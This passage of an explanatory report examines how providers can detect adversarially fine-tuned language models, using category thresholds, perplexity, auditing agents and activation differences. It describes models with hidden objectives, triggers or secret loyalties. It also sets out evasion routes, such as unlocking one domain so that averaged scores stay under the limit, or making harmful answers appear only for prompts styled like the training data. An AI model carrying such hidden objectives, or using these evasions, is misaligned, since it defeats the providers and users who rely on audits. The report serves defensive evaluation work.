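A model with a single unlocked domain can pass a test whose questions cover that domain. Suppose a test has 20 categories with equal numbers of questions. A tuned model complies with 95 percent of the requests in one category and none in the others. Its average is

$$\frac{1\times 95\% + 19\times 0\%}{20} = 4.75\%$$

A provider that allows up to 5 percent harmful answers overall would accept the model. If it reported each category separately, it would see 95 percent in one category and zero in the rest. The attack passes the overall check only if the model refuses almost every request in the other categories. If the model also complied with 1 percent of requests in each of the other 19, the average would be 5.7 percent and the model would fail the check.

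OpenAI already sets its limits by category, which is the right design, but the categories must be about as narrow as the domain an attacker wants, because averaging over a broad category can hide failures in one domain. Its "illicit" category covers advice on committing illicit acts in general, and the guide's example is shoplifting. If hacking made up a tenth of the questions in such a category, a model that complied with 95 percent of hacking requests and refused everything else would have a failure rate of only 9.5 percent for the category.

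Each category also needs enough questions to detect an attack that only partly succeeded. If the model complies with 30 percent of requests in the domain the attacker targeted, it would refuse all five questions in a five-question check about 17 percent of the time. With ten questions, it would refuse them all about 3 percent of the time.

With finer categories, a provider that blocks a model for failing any one of them is more likely to block an honest customer by mistake. If each of 20 categories had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, about 18 percent of honest customers' models would fail at least one. Retesting a failed category with new questions would remove most of these false alarms and require little extra testing.

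### When incoherent answers distort the score

Even a score for the right category can be wrong if the fine-tuned model no longer writes sensible text. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues showed this in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five ordinary, harmless datasets. They then had Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, judge the models' answers to 1,840 harmful prompts from existing benchmarks.

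Two of the datasets have very short answers. The answers are single letters in ARC, a set of school science questions, and "true" or "false" in BoolQ. Some models trained on these datasets answered harmful requests in the same way. A reply of "C" doesn't help someone plan a crime, but Llama Guard classed many such replies as unsafe.

The effect on the scores could be large. After training on ARC, the share of answers judged harmful rose from 6.8 to 35.8 percent for Qwen-8B and from 27.0 to 48.7 percent for Qwen-4B. After training on BoolQ, Qwen-4B's share fell to 5.2 percent. The incoherent replies probably explain much of the rise and may explain some of the fall, so these figures alone are weak evidence that training on science questions makes a model dangerous or that training on true-or-false questions makes it safe.

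The choice of questions and judge affected the results even when the answers made sense. Llama-8B trained on school mathematics was safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another, which contained only clearly malicious requests. For the smallest Llama, trained on Alpaca's general instructions, Llama Guard's measure of harmfulness fell between the first and fifth pass through the data, while a second judge's measure of compliance rose. A model can comply with a request in a general, harmless way, so the two judges were partly measuring different things.

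Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore measure safety together with capability. They would first choose the training settings that give the best results on the customer's task, because those produce the model that somebody would really use, and then measure its safety. They also recommend reporting perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a language model:

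$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $q(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ is the probability that a separate model, in their case the small and old GPT-2, assigns to token $t_i$ given the preceding tokens. If GPT-2 gave every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. High perplexity suggests the answer is incoherent and that a judge's verdict on it may be meaningless.

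Measuring both safety and task accuracy also shows how a defence affects what the model learns from fine-tuning. SafeLoRA, a method that pulls the weight changes from fine-tuning towards those associated with safety training, cut Llama-8B's rate of harmful answers only from 3.6 to 3.3 percent after training on science questions, while accuracy on the task fell from 74.1 to 67.7 percent. When Qwen-4B was trained on school mathematics, the same method improved both accuracy and safety.

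Their experiments covered small models and honest customers, but the argument applies at least as much to attacks, which can also leave a model with a high harmful score and useless answers. A drop on one general test, MMLU-Pro, is a fairly good sign of such damage. In *TamperBench*, when tampering lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10 percent, its scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least as much in 79 to 89 percent of cases. Perplexity is a much weaker check on its own, because a fluent lie can have the same perplexity as a fluent true statement.

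### Agents that inspect the data and the model

A provider can examine the training data and the original model as well as the fine-tuned model's answers to a fixed list of questions. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave the training data and both models to an auditing agent, a language model that investigates with tools and decides what to look at next.

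The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could read individual training examples or request a summary of the whole dataset. It could ask the original and tuned models the same question and compare their answers. It could also run the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues had built, as written or reworded to resemble the training data. At the end of each audit, it gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

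Egler and colleagues tried this on eight published attacks and five honest fine-tuning jobs, all on OpenAI models, with 20 audits of each for every set of tools. They chose attacks whose training examples look harmless one by one, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the datasets. The next table shows what share of the audits of attacked models raised an alarm when the threshold allowed false alarms in 0, 1 or 5 percent of the audits of honest ones:

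| What the agent could use | 0% false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions of its own to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| The 330 harmful instructions as written | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and its own questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, with the instructions adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
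| Training data and its own questions, with ten audits reviewed in an eleventh | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The ordinary refusal test in the second row missed four fifths of the attacks at the 1 percent level. Several of the attacked models gave harmful answers only when the prompt resembled their training data. The agent did much better once it could read that data, work out what kind of prompt to use, and rerun the harmful instructions in that form. With all tools, it flagged each attack in at least some audits, though at varying rates. It did worst with an attack whose data contained no hint of its purpose.

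Cost is unlikely to stop a provider from using such an agent. An audit using the training data and the agent's own questions took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Ten audits and a review might cost about a tenth as much as the training.

The results are much less encouraging for someone who downloads a derivative model from a hub. That person usually doesn't have the training data and has to rely on asking the model questions. The agent in the first row caught almost nothing, even though it could also compare the model with its original.

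Even for providers, the study covers only some of the attackers' objectives. Two of its eight attacks used insecure code, and the others were mostly meant to get harmful answers. None was meant to slant answers about a politician, improve the model's skill in a dangerous field or extract memorised text. The agent is instructed to look for harmful responses to harmless questions, so it might catch some slanted models, but nobody can estimate how many from these figures.

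### How often honest customers would trigger an alarm

The difference between 56.2 and 6.2 percent detection in the row for all tools is due to a single audit. Egler and colleagues ran 100 audits of honest models with each set of tools, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent means that one audit reached the threshold. Raising the threshold to avoid that alarm would reduce detection to 6.2 percent. One alarm in 100 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 percent, and with only five honest models, the rate among real customers could be quite different. The version with ten audits and a review is probably the more useful result, because it caught about half the attacks with no false alarms.

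Attackers are presumably rare among customers, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many wrong accusations. If a share $b$ of jobs are attacks, and the agent flags a share $d$ of attacks and a share $f$ of honest jobs, the chance that a flagged job is an attack is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose one job in a thousand is an attack. With $d = 0.562$ and $f = 0.01$, a flagged job has about a 5 percent chance of being an attack. Out of 10,000 jobs, the agent would flag about six of the ten attacks and about 100 honest jobs. A provider could have people review all the flagged jobs, but it couldn't fairly ban every flagged customer.

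Simple screening of uploads has the same problem. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged almost 11 percent of the examples in HelpSteer, an ordinary dataset of helpful answers. One flagged example came from a harmless passage about what death is and why people fear it.

Some of the agent's false alarms were reasonable. A model trained on harmless text in Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were of little use. The agent also gave high scores to a model trained to write insecure code for teaching, which an attacker could misuse. Other alarms were less reasonable, such as when the agent mistook a dataset about proteins and disease for false medical information.

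Egler and colleagues point out that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a harmless model. If so, audits that test whether a tuned model can do harm at all will produce more false alarms as auditors improve. Measuring how much more harmful the tuned model is than the original would be fairer, since the customer is responsible only for the change.

### Models with planted faults

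The agent grew out of work on hidden objectives. Egler and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise, which Anthropic called an auditing game, in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked a team of testers to find it. Anthropic later automated the testers' work with agents. The exercise is closer to the problem of detecting a secretly loyal model than any list of harmful questions is, because testers have to discover the model's objective rather than confirm that it breaks a known rule.

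The testers in such a game know that the model has a planted fault, so they can keep looking until they find it, and a wrong guess does little harm. A hospital that has downloaded a model doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it, and most of the models it tests will be sound. A method that finds the planted fault every time might still be useless to the hospital if it also reports faults in sound models.

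Planted faults may also be unusually easy to find. Wang and Bau noticed that such models chat clumsily, which could lead a tester to suspect them without understanding the fault. The agent gave some of its highest risk scores to a model with a hidden trigger, and Egler and colleagues suspect that the agent's training data described this kind of attack. It wouldn't have that advantage against a new kind of attack. The team tried and failed to distract the agent from an attack, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

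Researchers can also look for a planted fault inside the model by comparing its activations with those of the original. In the simplest version, they run the same ordinary texts through both models and average the difference at one layer:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h_{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_{\text{original}}(x_i)\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ texts, and $h$ is the list of activations that text produces. Small, unrelated changes tend to cancel out in the average. If fine-tuning shifted the activations in the same direction for every text, that direction remains, and researchers can try to work out what it represents, much as they do with refusal directions. Unlike a refusal test, this doesn't require guessing which question would reveal the fault.

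The method requires the original model, which a lineage test may help identify. It also requires access to the weights, so a customer of a closed service can't use it. It is most likely to succeed when the training data all concern one subject and the change shows up in ordinary text. An average over ordinary text could easily miss a behaviour that appears only in rare situations, as in Lamerton and Roger's loyal models. Egler and colleagues didn't give their agent access to activations, but they expect it would improve the agent's detection rate.

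### Tests that would settle the question

Each objective needs a test that asks for the thing the attacker changed, and nearly all of these tests work better with the original model as a baseline:

- For refusal removal, testers would ask harmful questions both plainly and in the style of any training data they have, then grade complete answers for harm and for sense.
- For one unlocked domain, they would report narrow categories separately and include fields that the customer had no reason to mention.
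- For added capability, they would remove the refusals from both copies and compare their scores on open questions and practical tasks in the dangerous field.
- For slanted answers, they would ask matching questions about rival candidates, companies or treatments.
- For insecure code, they would request ordinary programs in which security matters, then examine the results with several scanners and an independent reviewer.
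- For recalled text, they would give both copies the openings of known books and measure how many words each continues exactly.

An attacker can slant a model on any subject, but a tester can check a large number of subjects. Pelrine and colleagues' 15 hostile examples raised the share of negative answers about Hillary Clinton from 5 to 30 percent. By the sample-size formula applied earlier to DeepSeek-R1, asking each copy about 33 questions would usually detect a change of that size. A tester could therefore cover 1,000 public figures with 33,000 questions to each copy. At the usual 5 percent significance level, about 50 of the figures would show a difference by chance, and retesting those with new questions would cut the number to two or three. This method wouldn't catch a slant that appears only in a rare situation.

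Researchers would need a blind trial to find out how well any of these methods works. One group would fine-tune many copies of the same model, most for legitimate purposes and some for each harmful objective in the table. This group would check that each harmful copy does what an attacker would want and still works well otherwise. A second group would audit all the copies without knowing how many were harmful or what their objectives were. The first group should know the auditors' methods, since real attackers can read the same papers.

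The trial would need far more honest models than the five that Egler and colleagues used. A method with a true false-alarm rate of 1 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of checking 300 honest models without raising an alarm, so supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 percent would take roughly 300 honest models with no false alarms. The auditors should also work once with the training data, as a provider would, and once with only the weights, as someone who downloads a model from a stranger would.
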